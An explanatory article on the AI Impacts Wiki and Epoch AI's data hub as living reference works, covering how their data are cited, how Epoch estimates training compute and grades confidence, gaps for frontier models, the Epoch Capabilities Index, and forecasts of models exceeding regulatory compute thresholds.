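# Living wiki pages and open datasets in AI forecasting

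## What are living pages and datasets, and how do they differ from papers?

Living pages and datasets are reference works that their authors keep revising after publication. Two prominent examples come from AI forecasting, the study of how fast AI will develop and what effects it will have. One is the AI Impacts Wiki, the work of a small research group that collects evidence on questions such as when machines will match human abilities. The other is the data hub of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and the chips, data centers and money behind them.

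A living page is a reference page on one question that its authors intend to keep revising at the same address. A living dataset is a public table of records that its owners continually add to and correct. A paper, by contrast, has named authors, a date and a fixed text. Authors do correct papers and post new versions, but a new version has its own date and leaves the old one in place, whereas an edit to a living page replaces the earlier text.

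Much of Epoch's data concerns computing power. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second, which measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and Epoch AI counts both the initial training and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10^23 of them, and training Meta's Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, took about eight times that many operations. Developers finish training in weeks or months because they run thousands of chips at once.

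The same group produced both a well-known paper on training compute and the living dataset that grew out of it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. For a separate class of very large models, which they dated from late 2015, they estimated a doubling time of about ten months, but this rested on 16 models, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. The paper's figures are fixed, while the dataset kept growing. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The paper and the newer estimate use different selections of models,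 so the newer figure does not simply correct the older ones, but someone who reads only the paper will miss the later data.

The trade-off is that a living dataset has no fixed identity. Sevilla and colleagues asked readers to cite their dataset separately from the paper, under its own title and with nine named authors. The later public spreadsheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), kept that title but listed "Epoch" as the author and 20 people in the acknowledgements. The current citation is to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). The title, author and year have all changed, but the project is recognisably the same.

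### The AI Impacts Wiki

AI Impacts began as a website by Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers with ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), a targeted donation paid for moving the material to a sturdier platform. The project was based on the premise that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter a lot, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. A second premise was that people could already use available data to improve their guesses about those details, for example by tracking progress in subfields of AI or estimating how much computer hardware a human brain represents.

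AI Impacts organises its wiki as a collection of pages on particular questions or bodies of evidence, chosen because the answers bear on decisions people face now. It is meant for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policymakers. The high-level questions on the home page include whether AI is an existential risk to humanity, when AI systems will have all the capacities of humans, and how fast development is likely to be near human level. Many other pages are much narrower. According to one, which compares the energy efficiency of flying machines and flying animals, a monarch butterfly can travel further on one kilojoule than any known machine. That page is part of a group comparing the products of evolution with those of engineers.

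AI Impacts also wants its authors to revise these pages in light of outstanding disagreements and to refer to those disagreements explicitly. The pages are supposed to incorporate replies, while a paper usually defends a position and leaves the replies to other papers.

In December 2022 Stewart and Grace (2022) announced that a wiki would replace the research pages on the AI Impacts website. They explained that the pages had always functioned as something like a wiki, and that the new format would make clearer how they differed from blog posts. It would also be easier for readers to navigate and for researchers to update. AI Impacts (2023) reported in its newsletter for January to March 2023 that all its research pages were now on the wiki.

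Unlike Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit, the AI Impacts Wiki can be edited only by AI Impacts staff and a small set of colleagues. Visitors can read the pages and view their source text. Someone who wants to become an editor has to contact Grace, and everyone else can send suggestions through a feedback form. Restricting editing keeps out vandalism and careless edits, but it leaves all the revising to a few people. AI Impacts had seven full-time staff at the end of 2022, up from two a year earlier, and they had other research to do.

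Stewart and Grace also wrote in the same announcement that the group's output is "a bit harder to measure" than that of a more standard institution, because its work is largely a set of pages it plans to update, and its research does not necessarily appear as new pages. A researcher who spends a month repairing an old page may well have done something more useful than writing a new one, but has nothing to add to a list of publications. The announcement was also an appeal for donations, and donors tend to look at publication lists, among other things.

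### Epoch AI's data hub

Epoch's data began as a spare-time project, according to Henshall's (2024) TIME profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. Jaime Sevilla started a doctorate in Aberdeen in 2020 and noticed that nobody was systematically analysing trends in machine learning. He and his friend Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of academic papers and recorded how much computing power and data each important model had used.

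Their first release, written with Juan Felipe Cerón in 2021, was *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It recorded the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) in each of 139 systems. The three said that they had favoured academic publications, papers in English and systems they personally found interesting, and that they had quite likely made mistakes. They offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to $600. Sevilla also invited volunteers to join, and those who answered became the first Epoch team. The compute paper followed in February 2022, and at a retreat that April the group decided to become an organisation.

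On 19 June 2024 Epoch AI opened its data hub, a single place on its website for databases, charts and documentation. The hub started with two datasets. The larger covered over 800 notable models, which Epoch defines as those with a state-of-the-art result, many citations, wide use, a high training cost or historical significance. The other covered over 180 large-scale models, those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Visitors could compare the training compute of the largest models with the thresholds above which a law or rule applies.

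By late 2026 the hub covered much more than models. It included a catalogue of more than 170 AI chips, a list of over 500 large computing clusters, and estimates of who buys, owns and uses the world's AI chips. It also had figures on the revenue, funding and staff of AI companies, results from more than 40 benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, last updated on 23 November 2026, draws on satellite images and building permits. Some of the newer additions have little to do with computing power, such as polling on how employed Americans use AI at work, data from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 US survey panelists, and a count of mathematics papers whose authors acknowledge using AI.

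Epoch releases its data under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, redistribute and build on the data, commercially or not, if they credit the source. The licence covers benchmark scores but not the benchmarks' questions and answers, which belong to their creators. Epoch updates its downloadable file of AI models every day. The file is a CSV, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open, and its web address stays the same, so a researcher's script can fetch the newest copy automatically.

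### Citing something that changes

The constant address is convenient for analysis but bad for citation. Someone who follows a link from an article written in March will find the current table, which may no longer include the number the article cites.

The usual remedy is a retrieval date. Purdue OWL's *Reference List* explains that the widely used APA style calls for one when a page is likely to change over time, as a wiki is. Epoch includes one in its suggested citation. A retrieval date warns readers that the data may have changed, but it doesn't give them the old data. Tilburg University's *Retrieval dates in references to online sources* gives stricter and more helpful advice. It reserves retrieval dates for sources that change and have no archived version, and recommends linking to a stable archived version where one exists.

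The AI Impacts Wiki can meet this standard. Its page menu has an entry for old revisions, and each revision has its own dated link, so an author can cite the page as it stood on, say, 9 January 2024. A table of several thousand rows that changes daily is harder to cite, because the author may have used only part of it, and a reader who wants to check the result needs the same part in the same state.

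The most developed guidance on this problem comes from the Research Data Alliance, an international body that works on data sharing. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) sets out 12 recommendations, and their central idea is to cite a query instead of a file. Suppose a researcher wants all the notable models released before 2025. The data host keeps every version of the data and records when each change became visible. It stores the researcher's query with the time of the request and gives the query a permanent identifier that can go in a footnote. It also computes a checksum of the result, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the result changes. Years later, a reader can follow the identifier and run the query on the table as it was, and ideally also on the current table, to see whether later corrections affect the conclusion.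 ISO 690, the international standard for bibliographic references, recommends this approach.

Rauber and Parsons also advise against relying on version numbers that separate major from minor changes, because nobody can tell in advance which changes are minor. Correcting one typo may make someone else's result impossible to reproduce. They also advise hosts not to store periodic exports as a substitute for proper versioning, though exports are acceptable as an extra precaution.

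These recommendations are for hosts, and following them is a lot of work for a small organisation. Where a host offers only the current file, it makes sense for a user to save a snapshot, meaning a copy of the dataset as it stood on one date, and publish it with the analysis and a note of which rows went into the result. Epoch AI's licence permits this. A change log, or dated list of edits, also helps, but how much depends on what it covers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the models dataset has three entries between June 2024 and July 2025, all about the documentation and the layout of the table rather than the thousands of individual records.

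The reported size of Epoch AI's dataset varies by page and date. In June 2026, the overview in the documentation still listed "over two thousand" models. The main data page listed over 3,500 in July, a summary of the whole site listed 3,200 in September, and the documentation's table of fields listed 3,731 by November. The September figure is lower than the July one, so at least one of these pages must have been out of date.

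The hub's model count rose partly because Epoch changed which models it includes. The hub opened in June 2024 with a little over 800 models, and in under two and a half years it reached 3,731, more than four times as many. But on 22 July 2025 Epoch widened the scope of the documentation from notable models to every model it had on record, including those its staff had come across while studying other topics, such as AI for biology. The fourfold rise therefore doesn't measure how fast Epoch's coverage grew or how fast the world produced important models. A closer comparison is between the original 800 or so and the 1,128 models marked as notable in November 2026, which is growth of about 40 percent.

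Some of the 300 or so extra notable models behind the 40 percent may be decades old. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the annual AI Index report, relies on Epoch for its tally of notable models by country, and cautions in a footnote that Epoch continually adds historic models as well as new ones. There were over 180 large-scale models at the launch, and Epoch had flagged 521 by November 2026, but the flag also covers models that might not have reached 10^23 FLOP.

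## How does Epoch AI produce its figures, and how accurate are they?

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their models, so Epoch estimates most of the compute figures it gives for notable models. Some of these estimates are probably close, others could be wrong by a factor of 30, and many models have no figure. Llama 2-70B is a convenient record to follow because it is one of the best-documented recent models and Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the dataset's fields, uses it as the example throughout.

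### How a model gets into the table

Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and its staff add others they find in news coverage, papers and company announcements. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must have reliable documentation showing that it existed and was relevant to machine learning, include a component that learns, and have been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, while a theoretical work on the same kind of system does not because it reports no trained model.

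Epoch then decides whether the model is notable. Any one of these is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- a judgment by Epoch's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others

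Llama 2-70B qualifies as a notable model on the basis of its 16,911 citations, use, historical significance and training cost. Cost is borderline, because Epoch AI's estimate of about $1.1 million is just above the $1 million threshold and an estimate of this kind could easily be 10 percent too high. Meta released Llama 2 in several sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and Epoch AI prefers the version of a model family that used the most compute.

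Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018. In June 2026 the table had only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones mentioned in textbooks and reviews, so the early part of any long-run chart reflects which models later writers thought worth mentioning.

Epoch adds entries almost daily. It tries to add the most prominent models within days, while lesser ones may take months. New entries are often incomplete because staff fill in the easy facts first. Epoch AI's *Database updates* gives the compute estimate as an example of a detail that may come later. A recent model's cell may therefore be empty because the developer is secretive or just because nobody has done the calculation yet. At the start of each month, a script updates the citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, so a paper can pass the citation threshold years after its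 release.

Reviewers also check the entries, though not in great depth. Under the *Epoch Database Guide*, an older Epoch AI manual last edited in February 2024, they checked whether a model looked much larger than its peers or used far more compute than others from the same year, and they looked more closely at entries from new contributors. They did not have to redo all the work. These checks will catch a misplaced decimal point, but probably not an estimate that is double the true value.

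### Two estimates of one training run

If the developer reports training compute, Epoch enters that figure. If not, Epoch estimates it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the two main methods with worked examples.

One method starts from the hardware. Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. That is roughly 1,000 chips running for 72 days. The chips were Nvidia A100s, which can in theory perform about 312 trillion operations a second in the number format that Meta used. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so Epoch multiplies by a utilization rate, here 40 percent:

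311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The other method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and Meta went through the data once:

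6 × 70 × 10^9 parameters × 2 × 10^12 tokens = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9 percent. The methods share almost no inputs, so this agreement is good evidence that both results are roughly right. The recorded figure, about 8.1 × 10^23, lies between them.

However, the same record's utilization field contains 0.419 instead of the 0.40 used in the calculation. Dividing the compute estimate of 8.1 × 10^23 by what the chips could have done at full speed gives exactly 0.419, so someone appears to have derived the utilization from the estimate. Using the field to check the estimate would therefore be circular.

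When there is enough information for both methods, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because utilization is often a guess. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, which would put Llama 2-70B anywhere from 5.8 × 10^23 to 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Other records need more guesswork, such as the one for the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer's blog post gave only the chip type and a rough total of 2,500 chip-days. Epoch assumed 30 percent utilization and a number format that it thought a major company would have used by then, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

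Some developers disclose neither the hardware nor the size of a model. Epoch can then estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. This only works if the unknown model gained about as much ability per unit of compute as the known ones. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

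### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch grades its confidence in each estimate. The chart page for Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch's dataset, includes Epoch's descriptions of the grades. A Confident estimate might come from a technical paper in which a lab states how many chips it used and for how long. A Likely one might come from a detailed leak or from what an engineer said on a podcast. A Speculative one is a best guess, and Epoch warns that it may change substantially. Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

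The grades stand for 90% intervals with factors of 3, 10 and 30. Each interval runs from the estimate divided by the factor to the estimate multiplied by it. Even if Epoch grades every model correctly, about one true value in ten will fall outside its interval.

These are wide intervals, and they matter most near a compute threshold. Take an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a threshold of 10^25, the level in the EU's AI Act:

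| Grade | 90% interval for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Chance that the true value exceeds 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | about 85% |
| Likely | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | about 69% |
| Speculative | 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | about 63% |

The chances in the last column assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption, but not one Epoch states. If they do, a Speculative estimate of twice the threshold is only a little better than a coin toss at showing which side of the threshold the model is on. Even a Confident estimate of that size has an interval that includes the threshold. For the whole interval to lie above 10^25, a Confident estimate would have to be over 3 × 10^25 and a Speculative one over 3 × 10^26.

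Counts of models above a threshold have the same weakness. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Image and video models were especially hard to place because they had no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI judged them by users' preferences and their developers' computing power.

The grade describes the most uncertain of three figures: a model's training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. A model whose compute is well known can therefore have a low grade because the figure for its data is vague. It is also possible for a model to have a good grade but no compute figure.

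Epoch AI reports that its automated classification of one minor field, the number format used in training, was wrong for 4 percent of 192 test models. Nobody can check the accuracy of its compute grades this way unless developers later disclose the true figures, which they have stopped doing for the leading models.

### Errors in a trend

A trend can be estimated accurately even when the individual estimates behind it have large errors. If 100 models all have Speculative estimates, each good to within a factor of 30, and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the average on a logarithmic scale will be good to within a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI can therefore estimate growth much more precisely than it can estimate the compute of a particular model. It estimates that frontier language models' compute grows fivefold per year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

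Errors don't cancel out when all the estimates share them. If every estimate were twice too high, the trend line would be too high, but the growth rate would still be right because every point would have moved up by the same proportion. A shared error that grew over time would distort the growth rate too. If Epoch's estimates had been correct in 2020 but had drifted to twice the true values by 2025, growth that looked fivefold a year would really have been about 4.4-fold. If they had drifted to ten times the true values, it would have been about 3.2-fold. Neither problem would show in the scatter of the points around the line, and adding more models with the same error wouldn't help.

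Benchmark-based estimates are a plausible source of such a drift. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute, so Epoch AI will overestimate how much compute a new model needed whenever it compares that model with older, less efficient ones. These estimates are also useless for studying how ability depends on compute, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of such analyses, and a field in the table records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

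### The missing figures

In November 2026 only 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38 percent) had a compute figure. Epoch AI had parameter counts for 64 percent, training times for 15 percent and utilization figures for only about 2 percent. Most of the models in the table aren't notable, so the low share for compute is less of a problem. But Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, pointed out on 7 December 2026 that half of the notable models are missing from Our World in Data's compute chart because they lack even an estimate.

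The gap is serious because the missing models are mostly frontier models. Ritchie also went through a timeline of the leading models and found that developers had reported compute for none of them, and that almost none from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but runs without estimates may be larger. A trend that leaves out the biggest recent models could easily show a slowdown that never happened.

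The gap also affects Epoch's frontier label, which depends on a model's rank by training compute. A model without a compute estimate is hard to rank.

Ritchie's post summarises *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a longer Our World in Data article by Bachler (2026), written with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina. They want companies to publish the training compute of every model. AI improves partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better methods, but only the first requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which can take years to build. If most progress has come from compute, physical constraints may eventually slow it down, whereas if most has come from better methods, abilities could keep rising quickly and leave governments little time to react. The three compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered whether growth came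 from people working longer hours or from better machines.

They also argue that disclosure would be easy, since the companies already have the numbers. Epoch AI had made a similar request of researchers and engineers in *Please Report Your Compute*, and offered a calculator to help them.

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's post, objected that companies would count FLOP inconsistently and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new system. Epoch AI has had to deal with both problems. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which alone can double a figure. Epoch AI always counts it as two, but it doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Companies might also disagree about whether to include the training of an earlier model they built on.

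The objection is a good reason for companies to publish their counting rules along with their totals, but a weak reason to publish nothing. A total that may be off by a factor of two is much more useful than an estimate that may be off by a factor of 30, or no estimate at all. Disclosure would also let Epoch check its methods against true values. Working out how much progress comes from know-how would still require a good measure of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it is nearly impossible without compute figures.

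### Two definitions that don't match

Epoch's pages contain two apparent contradictions about its own categories, and they have different explanations.

The first concerns frontier models, which Epoch AI defined in September 2025, and still on 28 July 2026, as models in the top ten by training compute when they were released. By 8 October 2026 Epoch AI had changed this to the top five, and its field guide and download page gave the same number in November. Epoch AI offers the frontier models as a separate file, so a researcher who downloaded it in June and again in November would have got models selected under different rules. A trend fitted to the top five will usually lie higher than one fitted to the top ten, and it may also have a different slope.

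Epoch AI's pages disagree on how many citations a model needs to count as highly cited. The manual from early 2024 set the threshold at 1,000, and by June 2026 the documentation gave 5,000, but the main database page still gave 1,000 on 19 November 2026. Epoch seems to have raised the threshold without updating the main page. The documentation is the better guide, since the main page refers readers to it for the details.

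Epoch's change log doesn't show which rule applied on a given date, so a user has to compare saved copies of the pages to find out. As of 25 May 2026, no entry in the log mentioned the citation threshold, so Epoch either left out the change to 5,000 or made it in the three weeks before the documentation showed that figure. An entry from 2 May 2025 records a clarification of the frontier criterion but gives neither the old wording nor the new. The May 2026 version of the log also predates the switch from ten models to five, so it can't show whether Epoch recorded that change.

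## What do forecasters and policymakers gain from them?

A single estimate gives a forecaster a starting point, while a maintained series also gives a growth rate, and later entries can show that the rate has changed. Estimates of the world's AI computing capacity illustrate both uses and how easy it is to make mistakes when combining the two.

### From one estimate to a growth rate

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) gives a best guess of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s and a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21. GPUs are graphics chips that developers also use for AI, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips. For GPUs, which make up over 99 percent of the total, AI Impacts multiplied each year's worldwide spending by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, then reduced the result to account for chips that had since failed. It assumed, based on anecdotes,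 that a GPU lasts about six years.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that the figure for world computing capacity probably reflects maximum performance. The page uses the figure once, to calculate that training PaLM, a Google language model, took up about 0.01 percent of world capacity for 64 days. The calculation divides the operations Google's chips actually performed by what the world's chips could do at full speed, so PaLM's true share of the hardware was probably higher.

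Forecasters can't get a growth rate from the wiki. Its earlier estimate, from AI Impacts (2016), covers all the world's computers at the end of 2015, and the page now has a warning that it is out of date.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sell each quarter, drawing on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. It counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million.

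Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. On 29 October 2026, it also reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The doubling times follow from the growth rates:

doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

For 3.3-fold growth this gives 7.0 months, and for 2.5-fold growth 9.1 months.

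Epoch AI presents the first figure as growth in the total and the second as growth in additions, but it fitted both trends to quarterly sales. The trends differ mainly in the period they cover. Only the longer period includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may just reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

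When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. When growth in additions slows, growth in the total slows later. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the 2024 additions are counted as 1 unit, the 2025 additions were 2.7 units and the total rose from 1.35 to 4.05. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will be 6.75 units and bring the total to 10.8, an increase of about 2.7-fold. That is close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

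The choice of growth rate makes a big difference to a forecast. Over three years, capacity grows 36-fold at a rate of 3.3-fold a year and 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year. An older Epoch AI estimate of 2.3-fold a year, which covered only Nvidia's chips since 2019, would give 12-fold growth.

The AI Impacts figure and Epoch's series shouldn't be joined into one trend, because they measure different things. AI Impacts counted all GPUs, including those in ordinary computers, and measured their speed on 32-bit numbers. Epoch counts only AI chips sold since the start of 2022 and doesn't subtract those that have worn out. Its records for January 2022 to March 2023 add up to about 400,000 H100 equivalents, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is a tenth of what AI Impacts found for the same date. Fifteen million H100s come to about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Comparing that with the AI Impacts figure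 would suggest that capacity had grown only 1.6-fold a year, about half the rate in Epoch's own series.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring ability over time is harder than counting chips because benchmarks stop distinguishing the leading models once those models get nearly every question right. Developers then move on to harder benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common.

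The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The method came out of a project with Google DeepMind researchers called Rosetta Stone, and its basic equation is:

expected score = σ(slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores from models that took both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so forecasters can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI (2026) reports in its review of 2025 that the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores per model.

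Epoch defined a point on the scale only by assigning scores to two models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

Forecasters use the index to estimate software progress, the reduction in compute needed to reach the same ability. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, told Epoch AI that the group had used the ECI to estimate the recent rate of software progress. The group then used that rate in its model of when very capable AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve afterward. Such models multiply software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", so an error in the rate compounds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates of this progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over three years, the lowest would multiply efficiency by about 6 and the highest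 by about 150. A rate based on recent data is therefore useful, but forecasters can't get one from the index without compute figures, which are missing for many frontier models.

People can also use the index to test a trend they have already published. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, five points above the previous record. A straight line fitted to the 13 earlier record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table, the last from June 2026, reaches about 168 by 9 November. The new score is about six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. None of the earlier models was much more than two points from the line.

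That is a real miss for the trend, but there are reasons not to replace the trend line yet. Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last of the 13, extends about three points either side of the estimate. Epoch had also changed how it calculates the index five days before the release (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it probably explains little of the gap. They note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but call the score "just one data point". Several more scores above the old line would be much better evidence of acceleration, as would agreement from other measures. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tests for acceleration using the ECI, a mathematics index and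 the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI can complete half the time.

The new calculation gives forecasters the probability that one model is better than another, which they lacked before. Bogaart and her colleagues estimate a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The old scores would have shown only that Astra was ahead of both.

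### How many models will pass a threshold?

A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. One forecast from 2025 has a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, the level in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The median for 10^26 FLOP is 81. The forecasters relied mainly on Epoch's data on notable models. They used the 2017 to 2023 data to model how each year's releases would be distributed across levels of training compute, then counted how many exceeded each threshold.

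In May 2025 Epoch AI published its own projection from the same dataset, using a method that illustrates what the data contributes. Epoch first projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, computing speed per dollar, and how long training lasts. In the median scenario these grow by about 3-fold, 1.3-fold and 1.13-fold a year. Multiplied together, they give growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold Epoch assumes for compute. Epoch then estimates the compute of the year's other models relative to the largest, based on the pattern seen since 2010, and counts the models above the threshold.

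| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

Epoch's median forecast is about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, apparently meaning the start of that year. The other forecast gives about the same number for the end of 2028. That one-year difference is small compared with the gap between Epoch's own scenarios.

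Regulators could use these figures to plan their staffing. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so a rise to 165 would mean five times as many models to supervise in three and a half years. The figures could also help regulators choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier. A rule for models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover only about 11 new models in 2030 under the median scenario. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute, so a model similarly capable to one that would have worried a regulator in 2026 could be well below that threshold a few years later.

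The true workload may be larger than either forecast. Epoch counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, while a regulator might count them separately. Epoch's data is also less complete below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. If compute keeps growing as it has, 10^25 FLOP will also be far below the frontier by the end of 2028.

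Probably no one outside the companies will be able to tell which forecast was right. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight of the models had no numerical estimate. Epoch also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. If doubtful cases are as common in 2028 and 70 models are identified, the true total could be as high as about 117, so nobody could tell whether it had reached the forecast's lower bound of 103.

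Estimating compute from benchmark scores would fill some of the gaps. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose true compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they may get higher scores from the same training compute. All the record-setting models since late 2024 have been reasoning models. Regulators with the power to demand figures from developers could still check the forecasts.

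### Who uses the data, and for what?

The best-described policy use is in Germany. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank, told Epoch AI that the centre had relied heavily on the database of computing clusters for a report comparing Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's. He said the report had informed conversations with senior policymakers, but didn't mention any decision that resulted.

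Other official uses are less clear. Epoch's list of notable mentions in 2025 includes a US Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, but Epoch doesn't specify which of its figures they used. Epoch also consulted for the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, and briefed members of the US Congress and their staff. An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Epoch support and input throughout the threshold project, so at least one government was interested in the question. None of this shows that a government set or changed a rule because of the data.

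Researchers and funders have described more specific uses. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, said Epoch's reports had been a frequent source of values for an analysis of AI timelines that informs the funder's grantmaking. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a chatbot turn Epoch's statistics into a large deck of flashcards so he would know the right numbers for rough calculations. Most people may use reference data for calculations like these more often than for formal models.

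### Do forecasts get better?

Most of the evidence of benefit comes from Epoch AI itself. It counted 987,000 active website users in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before, and 107 notable mentions in media and reports, about twice as many. It selected the testimonials from its own survey and published them in a document that also asked for donations. Some of the praise came from clients. One of the quoted researchers works at Google DeepMind, which had commissioned the Rosetta Stone paper.

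These figures are good evidence that people find the data useful and trust it, but forecasters can cite data often without becoming more accurate. There appears to be no published study of whether access to Epoch's data or the AI Impacts Wiki improves forecast accuracy. The closest evidence is a back-test of the threshold projection, in which Epoch AI found its approach fairly effective even five years ahead. That supports extrapolating the trends, but it doesn't compare forecasters who had the data with forecasters who didn't.

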